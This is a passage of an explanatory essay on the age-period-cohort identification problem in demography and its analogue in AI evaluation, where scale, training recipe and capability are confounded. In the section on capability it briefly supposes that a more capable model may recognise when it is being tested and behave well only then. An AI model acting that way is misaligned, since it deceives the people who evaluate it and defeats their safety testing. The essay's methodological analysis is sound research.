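# The age-period-cohort identification problem and the confounding of capability, release date and training recipe in AI models

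## What is the age-period-cohort problem, and why does more data not solve it?

The age-period-cohort problem arises when researchers try to work out how much a trend in illness, income or opinion is due to people's age, the date they are observed (period) and the date they were born (cohort). Any two of these determine the third, so no dataset, however large, can contain people who differ in one but agree in the other two. Researchers therefore cannot divide a straight-line trend among the three from the data alone. Epidemiologists, sociologists and economists have argued for half a century about what to do instead. Research on artificial intelligence (AI) has a similar problem. Newer models come with both more training compute and later training methods, which makes it hard to tell which of these accounts for a change in how models behave on safety tests.

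### Frost's tuberculosis table

Epidemiology textbooks often introduce cohorts through tuberculosis, largely because of Wade Hampton Frost's work. *The Age Selection of Mortality From Tuberculosis in Successive Decades* (Frost, 1939) gives death rates from the disease in Massachusetts by age and sex, at ten-year steps from 1880 to 1930. Rates fell at every age over those fifty years, but the adult rate, which first peaked at ages 20 to 29 in 1880, peaked at ages 50 to 59 in 1930. In a 1935 letter, Frost suggested that tuberculosis could no longer kill many people in the vigour of early adulthood and now, rather like pneumonia, killed them later, when their resistance had declined.

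Then he rearranged the numbers. Boys aged 0 to 9 in 1880 were 10 to 19 in 1890, 20 to 29 in 1900, and so on up to their fifties in 1930, so their death rates run diagonally through the table. The rates below, in deaths per 100,000 men, come from the clean copy of Frost's figures in Comstock (2001), *Cohort analysis*.

| Age | All men observed in 1930 | Men aged 0–9 in 1880, followed through life |
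|---|---|---|
| 10–19 | 21 | 115 (in 1890) |
| 20–29 | 81 | 288 (in 1900) |
| 30–39 | 115 | 253 (in 1910) |
| 40–49 | 118 | 175 (in 1920) |
| 50–59 | 127 | 127 (in 1930) |

The generation of 1880 had its highest adult death rate from tuberculosis in its twenties, as did every other generation that Frost could follow. The rate of 127 at the peak of the 1930 curve was the lowest the 1880 generation had had since its teens. In 1930, men in their fifties died of tuberculosis more often than men in their twenties because their generation had had far more of the disease. Frost concluded that the high rates in old age were "the residuals of higher rates in earlier life", and that the steady age pattern within each generation pointed to fairly constant changes in bodily resistance.

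Frost did not explain the decline itself. Each generation may have had a lower lifelong risk than the one before it, perhaps because fewer children caught the infection. Or something may have reduced the risk for everyone alive, decade by decade. Later writers mostly took Frost's table as evidence for the generational account. Davenport (2013), in *Year of Birth Effects in the Historical Decline of Tuberculosis Mortality*, examined annual death records from several countries and doubted it. Where the records reached back to the start of the decline, it began at about the same time in many age groups, as one would expect if conditions improved for everyone. The shift of the peak towards later ages was also largely confined to men. Frost's own table is consistent with this, since the rate among Massachusetts women in 1930 was 92 for those in their twenties and only 47 for those in their fifties.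 Davenport suggests that smoking may have slowed the improvement among older men.

Davenport describes two earlier attempts to settle the matter with a formal model. Both used the Massachusetts figures, and they reached opposite answers although neither contained a calculation error. Sacher assumed that cohort effects were negligible for the early generations, and found that period effects fell steadily. Mason and Smith assumed that two neighbouring groups of young people had the same age effect, and found strong cohort effects and almost no period effects.

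### The model and the identity

Frost's layout, with ages down the side and dates across the top, is standard. Statisticians call it a Lexis table, after the nineteenth-century demographer Wilhelm Lexis. Mason and Wolfinger (2001), in *Cohort Analysis*, explain how to read it. Each row compares people of the same age at different dates, each column compares people of different ages at one date, and each diagonal follows one birth cohort through time. A table with I age groups and J periods has I + J − 1 cohorts, so three ages and three periods give five.

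The usual model of such a table treats each cell as a sum. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, write it as

Y = μ + α(age group) + π(period) + γ(cohort) + error

where Y is the outcome, μ is an overall level, and the other terms are the contributions of the cell's age group, its period and its cohort. The error term holds chance variation. If each contribution grows by equal steps, three slopes describe them, and the model becomes

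Y = μ + α·A + π·P + γ·C + error

with A, P and C for age, period and cohort. The trouble comes from the identity

P = A + C

If a woman born in 1950 answers a survey at age 30, the survey year must be 1980. Smith (2020) writes in *Age-Period-Cohort Analysis* that there are "only two pieces of information, not three". Period is the sum of birth year and age. When one variable is an exact weighted sum of others, which statisticians call linear dependence, a regression cannot estimate a separate slope for each variable.

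The proof takes one line. Choose any number v, add it to the age slope and to the cohort slope, and subtract it from the period slope. The fitted value of a cell changes by

v·A − v·P + v·C = v·(A + C − P) = 0

because A + C − P is zero for every person who has ever lived. The slopes (α + v, π − v, γ + v) therefore fit the data exactly as well as (α, π, γ), whatever v may be. Bell (2020), in *Age Period Cohort analysis*, calls the whole family the line of solutions: on a three-dimensional graph with one axis for each slope, the equally good answers form a straight line. Fixing any one slope picks out a point on it, and the other two follow. An assumption that does this, added to the data so that a single set of estimates results, is a constraint.

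### Three accounts of nine cells

An invented table shows how much answers that fit the data equally well can differ. It has three age groups, numbered 0 to 2 from the youngest, and three periods, numbered 1 to 3. The outcome in each cell equals the period number. Cohort is period minus age, so the earliest cohort is −1.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 0 | 1 (cohort 1) | 2 (cohort 2) | 3 (cohort 3) |
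| Age 1 | 1 (cohort 0) | 2 (cohort 1) | 3 (cohort 2) |
| Age 2 | 1 (cohort −1) | 2 (cohort 0) | 3 (cohort 1) |

Very different sets of slopes fit this table perfectly. Most people will say that the outcome rises by 1 with each period and that age and cohort have no effect, which gives slopes of 0 for age, 1 for period and 0 for cohort. Setting v to 1 changes the slopes to 1 for age, 0 for period and 1 for cohort. Period now has no effect, people's scores rise by 1 with each step of age, and each cohort starts 1 higher than the last. In the bottom right-hand cell, age 2 plus cohort 1 makes 3. If v is one half, all three slopes are 0.5, and the same cell is 1 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 3. If v is 10, each step of age or cohort raises the outcome by 10, while each period lowers it by 9.

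These are different claims about the world. Suppose the outcome is a measure of ill health. If only period matters, something in the surroundings is making everybody's health worse, and a government should look for it there. If age and cohort matter instead, the surroundings are not the cause. People's health declines as they age, and each generation starts out in poorer health than the last. The period account describes this table more simply, but preferring it for that reason is itself an assumption about how the world produced the numbers.

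Age, period and cohort trends can even cancel out completely. Gelman (2008), in *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses*, imagines that support for the American Democratic Party rises by one percentage point a year across the population, that every person drifts towards the Republicans by one point a year after the age of 18, and that each cohort is one point more Republican than the cohort born a year earlier. The three trends cancel in every cell, so a survey would show no change. Gelman says that such a combination makes little political sense, and he would prefer a framework in which researchers impose sensible constraints. That is a fair reply to the extreme cases, but it depends on knowledge of politics that researchers have to supply.

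### Why larger samples and other designs do not help

A larger sample reduces the error in the estimated average outcome for each cell. But the numbers in the nine-cell table had no error, and they still did not determine the slopes. Statisticians distinguish precision from identification, which is whether unlimited data of the kind at hand would determine a quantity. In *Age-period cohort models*, Fannon and Nielsen (2018) explain that enough data will determine the left-hand side of the equation, the predicted outcome for each combination of age and cohort. It will not determine the separate linear trends on the right-hand side, because many sets of trends add up to the same predictions.

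Adding more ages, more decades or finer birth dates doesn't solve the problem, because age still equals period minus cohort in every new cell. Replacing straight lines with a separate effect for each age group, period and cohort doesn't help either, because those effects can still contain a linear trend that can be shifted from one set to the others without changing the fit. The sociologist Norval Glenn objected that the additive model is too restrictive, since a cohort's effect may grow and then fade as its members age. But Fosse and Winship point out that every interaction added to the model leaves one more quantity unidentified.

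The two most common study designs, the cross-section and the panel, cannot isolate the age slope α. A cross-section observes people of many ages at one date. A person who is one year older was also born one year earlier, so the measured slope is the age slope minus the cohort slope, α − γ. A panel follows the same people over time. If they all belong to a single cohort, a person who is one year older is also living one year later, so the measured slope is the age slope plus the period slope, α + π. Fosse and Winship derive both results and say that researchers who believe such data are immune to the problem are incorrect. Adding v to α and γ and subtracting it from π changes neither α − γ nor α + π, so the data can identify these combinations but not α itself.

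In Frost's table, whether ageing from one's forties to one's fifties raises or lowers the death rate depends on what we assume about cohort and period. In the 1930 column, the rate rises from 118 per 100,000 for people in their forties to 127 for those in their fifties. If cohort made no difference between these two groups, ageing added 9 deaths per 100,000. For the generation of 1880, the rate fell from 175 to 127 between the same ages, so if period made no difference, ageing lowered the rate by 48.

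Combining the designs does not solve the problem. Repeated cross-sections, or several cohort studies side by side, include people who vary in age, period and cohort, and they allow a third comparison, between people of the same age at different dates. But its result follows from the other two. Men in their forties died of tuberculosis at a rate of 175 in 1920 and 118 in 1930, a fall of 57. The other two comparisons showed a fall of 48 and a rise of 9, and −48 − 9 = −57. In the notation of the model, π + γ = (α + π) − (α − γ). The three comparisons therefore give only two independent facts, which are not enough to determine three slopes.

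### What an "effect" of age, period or cohort means

Experimenters measure the effect of a treatment by changing it and holding everything else constant. Nobody can do this with age, period or cohort, because a person's birth date and the calendar date determine their age. Bell remarks that separating the three would take some ageing technology or a time machine.

Most writers on the subject accept that age, period and cohort cause nothing by themselves. Fosse and Winship treat them as stand-ins for sets of causes that the researcher has usually not measured, so "period effect" is shorthand for whatever causes went with the date. With tuberculosis, age stands for the body's changing resistance, period for new medical techniques, new diagnostic tools and changes in how officials classified deaths, and cohort for the general health and immunity that a generation acquired. The slope on cohort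 is then the total contribution of the causes that go with birth date.

This view makes the question meaningful. Nobody can change a person's birth year, but a health service can lower the risk of childhood infection, and it is reasonable to ask how much effect that would have. Bell holds, against an earlier argument by the statistician Harvey Goldstein, that age, period and cohort may all have causal effects even though no one can vary them separately. The view also suggests how researchers might avoid the problem. Fienberg and Mason, in *Identification and Estimation of Age-Period-Cohort Models*, remark that it does not arise when researchers have more direct measures of what age, period or cohort represent, such as income or exposure to infection, since these need not obey P = A + C.

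However, as Bell warns, knowing a cause does not always show whether it belongs under age, period or cohort. A medical advance acts as a period effect if it helps patients of all ages at once and as a cohort effect if it reaches only children, who carry the benefit through life, and many advances do some of both.

### Half a century of attempts

German demographers were plotting mortality by age and date in the 1860s, and a 1965 essay by the sociologist Norman Ryder made the cohort a central idea in his field. The statistical argument in its present form dates from the 1970s. Mason, Mason and colleagues (1973), in *Some Methodological Issues in Cohort Analysis of Archival Data*, warned that including only two of the three variables risks spurious results, and proposed estimating all three together with the additive model above, later called the accounting model. They showed that assuming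 two categories, such as neighbouring age groups, have equal effects is enough to yield a single set of estimates. They also tested the method on hypothetical data with known effects, and reported that meaningful results were hard to get unless the researcher started with fairly strong hypotheses about how ageing, period and cohort work.

Fienberg and Mason clarified the limits of this argument in 1979. Models that equate one pair of categories all fit the data identically, whichever pair the analyst chooses, but the estimates of every effect change with the choice. In the nine-cell table, equating two age groups gives the period account, and equating two periods gives the account by age and cohort. A researcher has to choose between them on grounds from outside the data. Fienberg and Mason traced the problem to the straight-line parts of the three effects. In 1983 Holford, using prostate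 cancer mortality in the United States as his example, proposed reporting the quantities that are the same whichever constraint the analyst picks. For evenly spaced data, these include each effect's departures from a straight line, but only certain combinations of the three slopes.

Many researchers have since tried to estimate the slopes themselves. Some assume that certain effects are equal, some use general-purpose estimators that choose a point on the line of solutions by a mathematical rule, and some replace dates with measured causes. Fosse and Winship count hundreds, perhaps thousands, of articles and dozens of books on the subject, and report that no solution has gained wide acceptance. Bell says that no solution exists, because any answer about the slopes must rely on theory that is independent of the data.

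Some researchers regard the search as misguided. Smith argues that it rarely makes sense to treat period and cohort as two steady, simultaneous trends, and that generations are worth studying for particular things that happened to them. His example is American women gaining the vote in 1920. Women who had lived longer without the vote used it less for the rest of their lives, while those who were too young in 1920 to have noticed their exclusion voted much as men of their age did. A break at a known date leaves a bend in the data, which can be estimated despite the identity. The argument is persuasive for generations marked by a single event, but it is less useful for explaining a smooth decline over fifty years, like the one Frost faced.

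## What takes the place of age, period and cohort for an AI model?

An AI model has a release date, a test date, a training budget and a set of training methods. The table below shows three ways to match these to age, period and cohort, since no single way is obvious. In each column, the top entry is the sum of the two beneath it, just as period is the sum of age and cohort.

| Demography | Dates of release and testing | Dates of the recipe | Compute and capability |
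|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Evaluation date | Release date | Capability (K) |
| Age | Time since release | Recipe's age at release | Scale (S) |
| Cohort | Release date | Recipe vintage | Recipe efficiency (Q) |

Scale is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in factors of ten. The recipe is everything else that shapes the model, including its architecture, data and training methods.

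### Release dates and test dates

The most literal analogy treats a model's release date as its birth date. A model released in March 2024 and tested in March 2026 is two years old. A model's evaluation date always equals its release date plus its age, so testing more models on more dates would not separate the linear effects of these three variables.

People's bodies change as they get older, but a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its responses, stay the same unless the developer alters them. Other changes happen outside the model. Attackers, who look for prompts that make a model misbehave, learn more about its weak points the longer it has been available. Their knowledge of a particular model belongs under age, because it builds up from the release date. Researchers also revise their test suites and the software that runs the tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*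 (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) warns that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, on the amount of computation a model may use to answer, and on the scaffold, the software that supplies it with instructions and tools. Changes to test suites and software belong under period, because they affect every model tested from then on.

Researchers can remove much of this variation by running the weights of ten models from different years on the same questions, with the same software, in one afternoon. Frost could not do the equivalent in 1930, because he could no longer examine the generation of 1880 at age twenty. The models' scores form a cross-section, and their slope across release dates is the cohort slope minus the age slope. If the weights and questions are fixed, it is reasonable to assume the age slope is zero, which leaves the cohort slope. This assumption is less safe for a test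 that includes published attacks, because attackers have had more time to work on the older models.

Even when all models are tested on the same day, release date and the test suite are linked in another way, because developers who know a test can prepare later models for it. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) compared 56 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After allowing for the compute used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, they found that models from after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on similar tasks. The older models gained far more from it, and the gap became small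 and statistically insignificant.

They concluded that most of the newer models' advantage came from more practice at this kind of task. The experiment tested capability, but developers can also train a model for the format of a well-known safety test. The same remedy, extra training, would be awkward there because training against an unwanted behaviour would remove what the test measures.

Even a perfect estimate of the effect of release date would not explain why newer models behave better or worse. Release date, like birth date, is a stand-in for what changes with it, in this case both compute and training recipes.

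### The date of a recipe

A company may release a model in 2026 that it trained with the methods of 2024. The model's recipe vintage is then 2024, and its recipe is two years old at release. Release date always equals recipe vintage plus the recipe's age at release, so this identity is exact too.

Vintage, release date and the recipe's age could each affect an alignment score, which is the rate of unwanted behaviour in tests, so lower is better. Vintage stands for the methods, such as a technique for training models to refuse dangerous requests. Release date stands for conditions that all developers face at the time, such as what regulators and customers expect. The recipe's age stands for experience, since developers who have used a recipe for two years have had time to find its faults. As in the nine-cell table, a steady fall in the score with release date alone would fit the data exactly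 as well as equal falls with vintage and the recipe's age.

The simplest approach is to assume that all developers use the latest recipe, so that vintage and release date coincide. In *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, Anson Ho says that an earlier paper of his treated progress in methods as depending only on time. This amounted to assuming that every laboratory's methods were equally good at any given date. He calls the assumption clearly false, because some laboratories have better algorithms and data than others.

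Vintage is also hard to date, because a recipe combines methods of different ages, but researchers can choose the combination in an experiment. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small versions of the Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. They gave one version modern components and restored four early design choices in another to approximate the first Transformers. They trained both in the 2020s, so the vintage changed while the date did not, and the recipe's age changed by the same number of years as its vintage.

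### Capability as the sum of scale and recipe

Neither set of dates includes capability, which is what people usually have in mind when they ask whether more advanced models are safer. The matching that does include it starts from an idea in research on AI progress. A better recipe lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers therefore often define a model's effective compute, as Epoch AI explains, as its training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from its recipe. Suppose a developer spends 10^25 operations on a model, and the recipe needs only a tenth as much compute as some older reference recipe. The model's effective compute is 10^26 operations, because the older recipe would have needed that many to match it. Counting in factors of ten turns the multiplication into a sum:

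K = S + Q

Effective compute (K) is the sum of scale (S) and recipe efficiency (Q), so in the example 26 = 25 + 1. K can stand in for capability because models with the same effective compute should perform equally well.

Nobody observes Q directly. Ho and colleagues inferred it from test results. They combined 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, into a single capability number for each of 179 models. They then fitted the equation

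capability = k·log(compute) + b

where k is what extra compute adds under a fixed recipe and b is what the recipe contributes. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because each generation includes four models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe. For every other model, b is the part of its capability that compute does not account for. Capability has no natural unit, but dividing the equation by k expresses everything in units of compute and gives K = S + Q. Analysts who work this way get Q by subtracting S from K, so the identity holds by construction.

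If an alignment score depends on all three, the simplest model is

score = constant + bK·K + bS·S + bQ·Q

The slope bK is the effect of capability itself, however the developer obtained it. A more capable model may understand instructions better, or it may be better at recognising when it is being tested and behaving well only then. The slopes bS and bQ are the effects of scale and recipe, respectively, beyond the capability each provides.

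As in demography, the individual slopes are not identified, because one can subtract any number v from bK and add it to both bS and bQ without changing a predicted score. But substituting S + Q for K gives

score = constant + (bK + bS)·S + (bK + bQ)·Q

and v cancels out of both sums. The sums are estimable quantities, which come out the same whichever constraint an analyst chooses. The first, bK + bS, is the effect of training with ten times the compute and the same recipe. The second, bK + bQ, is the effect of using the same compute and a recipe that is ten times as efficient. Their difference, bS − bQ, compares two equally capable models, one of which had ten times the compute and the other a recipe ten times as efficient.

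Developers can make a model more capable only by changing its compute or recipe, so no practical decision depends on bK alone. Anyone who knows a planned model's S and Q, and the two sums, can predict its score. Fosse and Winship likewise say that in demography, linear forecasts from an age-period-cohort model do not suffer from the identification problem. The identity still prevents a full explanation. If a tenfold increase in compute lowers the score, no data on K, S and Q will show whether it did so by making the model more capable or in some other way.

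### How fast scale and recipes advance

The two sums are identified only if the data include models whose scale and recipe vary separately. In practice, both have grown every year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's overview of its findings gives a 90 per cent interval of four to six for that factor.

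Estimates for recipes are far less certain, partly because researchers measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives one of the lowest, based on a competition to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible, with the data and model size fixed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the falling price of running models and adjusts for competition and cheaper hardware, so it concerns efficiency in use and supports an estimate for training only indirectly. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a high estimate, based on how quickly the smallest amount of compute used to reach a given level of capability falls.

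| Source | What grows | Growth a year | In factors of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Training compute | 5× | 0.7 |
| Gundlach | Recipe efficiency, with data and model size fixed | 1.6× | 0.2 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Efficiency of running a model | 3× | 0.5 |
| Ho and colleagues | Recipe efficiency, from benchmark scores | 6× (range 1× to 50×) | 0.8 |
| Epoch AI | Recipe efficiency, best guess for all stages of training | 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) | 1.0 |
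| MIRI | Recipe efficiency, from the least compute at each level of capability | 60× | 1.8 |

The highest estimate of yearly progress is nearly forty times the lowest. Two of the studies that Epoch AI lists, both mainly about pretraining, estimate recipe progress at threefold a year, or about 0.5 orders of magnitude. That is a cautious figure to use in an example.

### Two stories about the same four models

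Suppose a company releases one model a year. The numbers are invented, but the growth rates are realistic. Each year S rises by 0.7 and Q by 0.5, so K rises by 1.2. The alignment score, which is the percentage of test conversations in which the model does something unwanted, falls by 0.6 points a year.

In story A, capability makes models behave better, with bK = −0.5, and the other slopes are zero. The yearly change is 1.2 × (−0.5) = −0.6. In story B, capability makes models behave worse, with bK = +0.25, but better recipes include better safety training, with bQ = −1.8. The yearly change is also 1.2 × 0.25 + 0.5 × (−1.8) = 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6.

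The table gives S, Q and K as differences from the first model. The last two rows describe models the company has not built.

| Model | S | Q | K | Actual score | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Year 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Year 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Year 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Year 3 recipe, ten times the compute | 3.1 | 1.5 | 4.6 | none | 7.70 | 8.45 |
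| Year 3 recipe, year 0 compute | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | none | 9.25 | 7.68 |

Both stories fit all four releases perfectly, but they predict opposite effects from scaling up. If the company trains its latest recipe with ten times the compute, the score falls by 0.5 in story A and rises by 0.25 in story B. A company that believed story A might expect safety to improve as it scaled up. In story B, all the improvement of the past three years came from the recipes, and scaling up without improving them would make the models worse.

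There are many more stories like these. Any values of the two sums will fit as long as

0.7·(bK + bS) + 0.5·(bK + bQ) = −0.6

so the possible answers again form a line. The ambiguity does not depend on the choice of growth rates either. If recipes advanced by 1.0 a year instead of 0.5, story A would need a bK of about −0.35 and story B a bQ of about −1.03. The stories would still disagree about whether extra compute makes the score better or worse.

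Data on real models have the same gap. Epoch AI points out that these data do not show what would have happened if OpenAI had scaled up GPT-4 tenfold with the techniques of the time.

The estimates of Ho and colleagues show how the trade-off works when the outcome is capability itself. From the LLaMA 2 models, they estimated a high return to compute, which left 0.26 capability points a year for better recipes. The LLaMA 3.1 models gave a lower return, which left 0.40. If compute grows fivefold a year, a simple calculation attributes 0.32 points a year to compute in the first case and 0.19 in the second, so the total is nearly 0.6 either way. The trend among leading models roughly fixes this total, but the split depends on the comparison within a single family of models. Estimated recipe progress is a factor of 4 a year with the LLaMA 2 figure and 20 with the LLaMA 3.1 figure.

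### Exact dependence and strong correlation

Stories A and B make different predictions for models that nobody has built yet, so new data could distinguish them. New data cannot distinguish some other pairs of stories. Suppose that in story A′ capability has no effect, while scale and recipe efficiency each lower the score by 0.5 per factor of ten. The prediction is then −0.5·S − 0.5·Q. Because K = S + Q by definition, this equals −0.5·K, the same prediction as in story A. The two stories therefore make the same prediction for every model that anyone could build.

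S and Q rise together because companies have usually spent more on compute while improving their methods, not because any definition connects them. If every model had followed this trend exactly, as in the invented example, a regression could not separate their effects, just as in the age-period-cohort problem. Adding more on-trend models, whose scale and recipe have both advanced at the usual pace, would not help. Separating the effects requires at least one off-trend model, in which only scale or only the recipe has advanced at that pace. In the example, the scaled-up model scores 7.70 in story A and 8.45 in story B, so testing that one model would decide between the stories if the test's error were well below 0.75 points.

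Real models scatter around the trend, so the correlation r between S and Q is below 1. Statisticians measure the cost of such a correlation by the variance inflation factor,

1 / (1 − r²)

A correlation of r between S and Q multiplies the variance of an estimated slope by 1/(1 − r²), the variance inflation factor, compared with a dataset that has the same spread in S and Q but no correlation. Only the share of the variation in S that is independent of Q, 1 − r², helps a regression separate their effects. The factor is about 10 at r = 0.95 and about 50 at r = 0.99, so an analyst would need about 10 or 50 times as many models to match the precision of uncorrelated data. If r is exactly 1, the factor is infinite.

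A small increase in scatter around the trend greatly reduces the collinearity. Suppose the releases in the example are spread evenly over four years and only their compute departs from the trend. If the typical departure is a factor of 1.3, the correlation is 0.99. At a factor of 1.8, the correlation falls to 0.95 and the variance inflation factor is a fifth as large.

Extending the data from four years to eight adds models, but each added model is no more informative about the separate effects than one from the first four years. If the scatter stays at 1.8, the correlation rises to about 0.99 because the trend accounts for more of the variation, but the spread in S also grows, and the two changes cancel out. Models that depart further from the trend would help more.

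### Models that departed from the trend

GPT-5, released in 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Until then, each GPT release had been about 100 times larger than the last, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* in Transformer, a publication about AI. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes the change to OpenAI's focus on post-training, the later stage in which developers use examples and feedback to shape what a model does. The comparison covers only the final training run, and total spending on development was probably higher for GPT-5. Ho and colleagues rate GPT-5's capability at 2.65 and GPT-4.5's at 2.09, so the improved recipe more than made up for the smaller scale.

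Some comparisons come close to isolating one of the two sums. The members of a LLaMA generation share a recipe and differ in compute, so running one alignment test on all of them would estimate bK + bS. Estimating the other sum, bK + bQ, requires models with equal compute and different recipes. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-3 (2020) and gpt-oss-20b (2025), which had about the same training compute, though the later model does much better on MMLU. An alignment test on this pair would roughly estimate the product of bK + bQ and the difference in Q.

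A single pair of models is weak evidence, though. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with about a fifth of the training compute and similar performance. It is far more likely that the two companies had recipes of different quality all along than that recipes improved this much in a month. Epoch AI notes that progress at that rate would raise efficiency by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year. Off-trend models may also be unusual in other ways, since developers choose how much compute to spend partly based on how good their recipes are.

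A large set of models of many sizes is a better source than a list of each year's largest models, which would barely reveal the advantage of newer models at equal compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could estimate this advantage because the 56 models they studied have between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and many newer models are smaller than many older ones.

### Where the sum is only approximate

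P = A + C holds exactly for every person, whereas K = S + Q is a definition that describes real models only as well as its terms are measured. Benchmarks do not measure capability exactly, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number could. They found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. If Q is calculated by subtracting S from K, any error in K goes into Q. A developer who prepares a model especially well for benchmarks will therefore seem to have a more efficient recipe, and a regression may then wrongly attribute a change in alignment to better recipes.

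With an imperfect measure of capability, a regression can produce three separate slopes, but this may not solve the identification problem. If an analyst estimated Q separately, for example from laboratory experiments, the benchmark score would no longer equal S + Q exactly. The slope on capability would then come entirely from the differences between the two. Where those differences are due to chance or to practice on the tests, the slope measures how alignment varies with luck or practice, which have little to do with capability.

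The sum also assumes that a better recipe saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Epoch AI makes this assumption only for simplicity, and Gundlach and colleagues found that some gains grow with scale and that combining separate improvements yields less than the product of their individual gains. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can also make the small model look extremely efficient, because its S excludes the compute that went into the larger model. Epoch AI notes that developers could not necessarily use the same method to go beyond the larger model's capability.

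The equation for the alignment score has the same weakness. It gives a better recipe the same effect on behaviour at every scale, although some methods may work only on large models. Epoch AI suggests that training on human feedback would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2.

Q also measures only how much compute a recipe saves, and the parts of a recipe that matter most for alignment may save none. Gundlach and colleagues note that constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a set of written principles, changes how useful the model is without making pretraining more efficient. The equation would predict the same score for two models with the same S and Q, even if one had thorough safety training and the other had none. The slope bQ therefore measures the effect of safety training only to the extent that developers have improved safety training and efficiency together,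 and a developer could stop doing so at any time.

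## What can a release trend show before any constraint is imposed?

Four releases whose alignment scores fall by the same amount each year let us estimate some quantities, as a table of death rates does, but they do not show whether capability, scale or better recipes caused the fall. The estimable quantities are those that stay the same when we add any number v to the age and cohort slopes and subtract it from the period slope.

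| Quantity | Formula | Change caused by the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted value of a cell | α·A + π·P + γ·C | v·(A − P + C) = 0 |
| Change as a cohort ages | α + π | v − v = 0 |
| Change between dates at a fixed age | π + γ | −v + v = 0 |
| Difference between ages at one date | α − γ | v − v = 0 |
| Second difference of the age effects | α(a) − 2α(a − 1) + α(a − 2) | v·[a − 2(a − 1) + (a − 2)] = 0 |
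| Age slope alone | α | v |

Nielsen (2015), in *Identification in apc package*, checked the first row on Belgian lung cancer data with eleven age groups and four periods. He wrote the estimates in three ways that treated the linear trends differently. The fitted values differed by a total of less than one ten-trillionth across all 44 cells, which is rounding error.

Cross-sections and panels estimate sums of slopes. Nielsen (2022) notes in *Two-sample age-period-cohort models with an application to Swiss suicide rates* that people often call a separate slope identified after assuming another is zero, although its value depends on that assumption.

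### Second differences

A second difference is one step in a trend minus the step before it. If an effect rises by 2 and then by 5, the second difference is 3. *Age-period-cohort models for individual-level data* (Fannon, 2020) calls this an acceleration. The shift adds the same amount v to every step, so subtracting one step from another cancels it.

If the outcome in the third period of the nine-cell table is 4 instead of 3, the period effects in the account where only period matters are 1, 2 and 4, and their second difference is 4 − 4 + 1 = 1. Setting v to 1 changes the period effects to 0, 0 and 1, and the second difference is still 1 − 0 + 0 = 1. The period trend bends upwards at the third date in both accounts, although period matters before that date only in the first.

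By Fannon's count, a model with an overall level and a separate effect for every age group, period and cohort has four more parameters than any dataset can determine. Three of them only set the zero points of the age, period and cohort effects, and the fourth is v. In the nine-cell table, the model has 12 parameters, and the data determine eight quantities: one level, two slopes and five second differences.

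Adding up the second differences gives a trend's whole departure from a straight line. Nielsen's software tilts each curve so that it starts and ends at zero, which leaves only this departure. Fannon reports that unemployment in the United States has a convex relationship with age, meaning that the curve bends upwards. This does not show whether ageing raises or lowers unemployment. For example, effects of 2, 1 and 2 form a U. Adding a slope of 1 turns them into 2, 2 and 4, which never fall, but the second difference is still 2.

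The economist David McKenzie used Mexican surveys that recorded consumption every two years. He found a negative second difference for 1996 and attributed it to the 1995 peso crisis. Fannon explains that this could mean consumption grew more slowly than in the previous two years or that it fell faster. Either would answer the question of whether something had depressed consumption.

### Forecasts

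A forecast that extends all three trends in a straight line is also unchanged by the shift, because future cells obey P = A + C. In the original nine-cell table, every account then predicts an outcome of 4 for the youngest group in period 4. But if a forecaster assumes that the period effect stops growing after period 3, the account where only period matters predicts 3, while the account by age and cohort still predicts 4 because it has no period effect. A forecast therefore avoids the identification problem only if the method of extending the trends gives the same result for every account. Fannon adds that such forecasts assume no structural change, and that a forecaster must also predict any future bends.

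### The Americans born after 1947

Reynolds (2024), in *Local Average Cohort Effects*, used second differences to test his earlier finding that the health and skills of Americans born after 1947 declined relative to the trend among earlier cohorts. He studied the hourly wages of about 970,000 men, the birth weights of more than 75 million babies by their mother's year of birth, and the death rates of men and women.

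To see how the method works, take the wages of 33-year-olds in 1981, who were born in 1948, and subtract those of 33-year-olds in 1980, who were born in 1947. Then do the same for 34-year-olds, which compares the cohorts of 1947 and 1946. Age is constant within each comparison, and both comparisons include whatever changed between 1980 and 1981. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

[γ(1948) − γ(1947)] − [γ(1947) − γ(1946)]

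which is the second difference of the cohort effects. Reynolds averaged it over all the years in his data.

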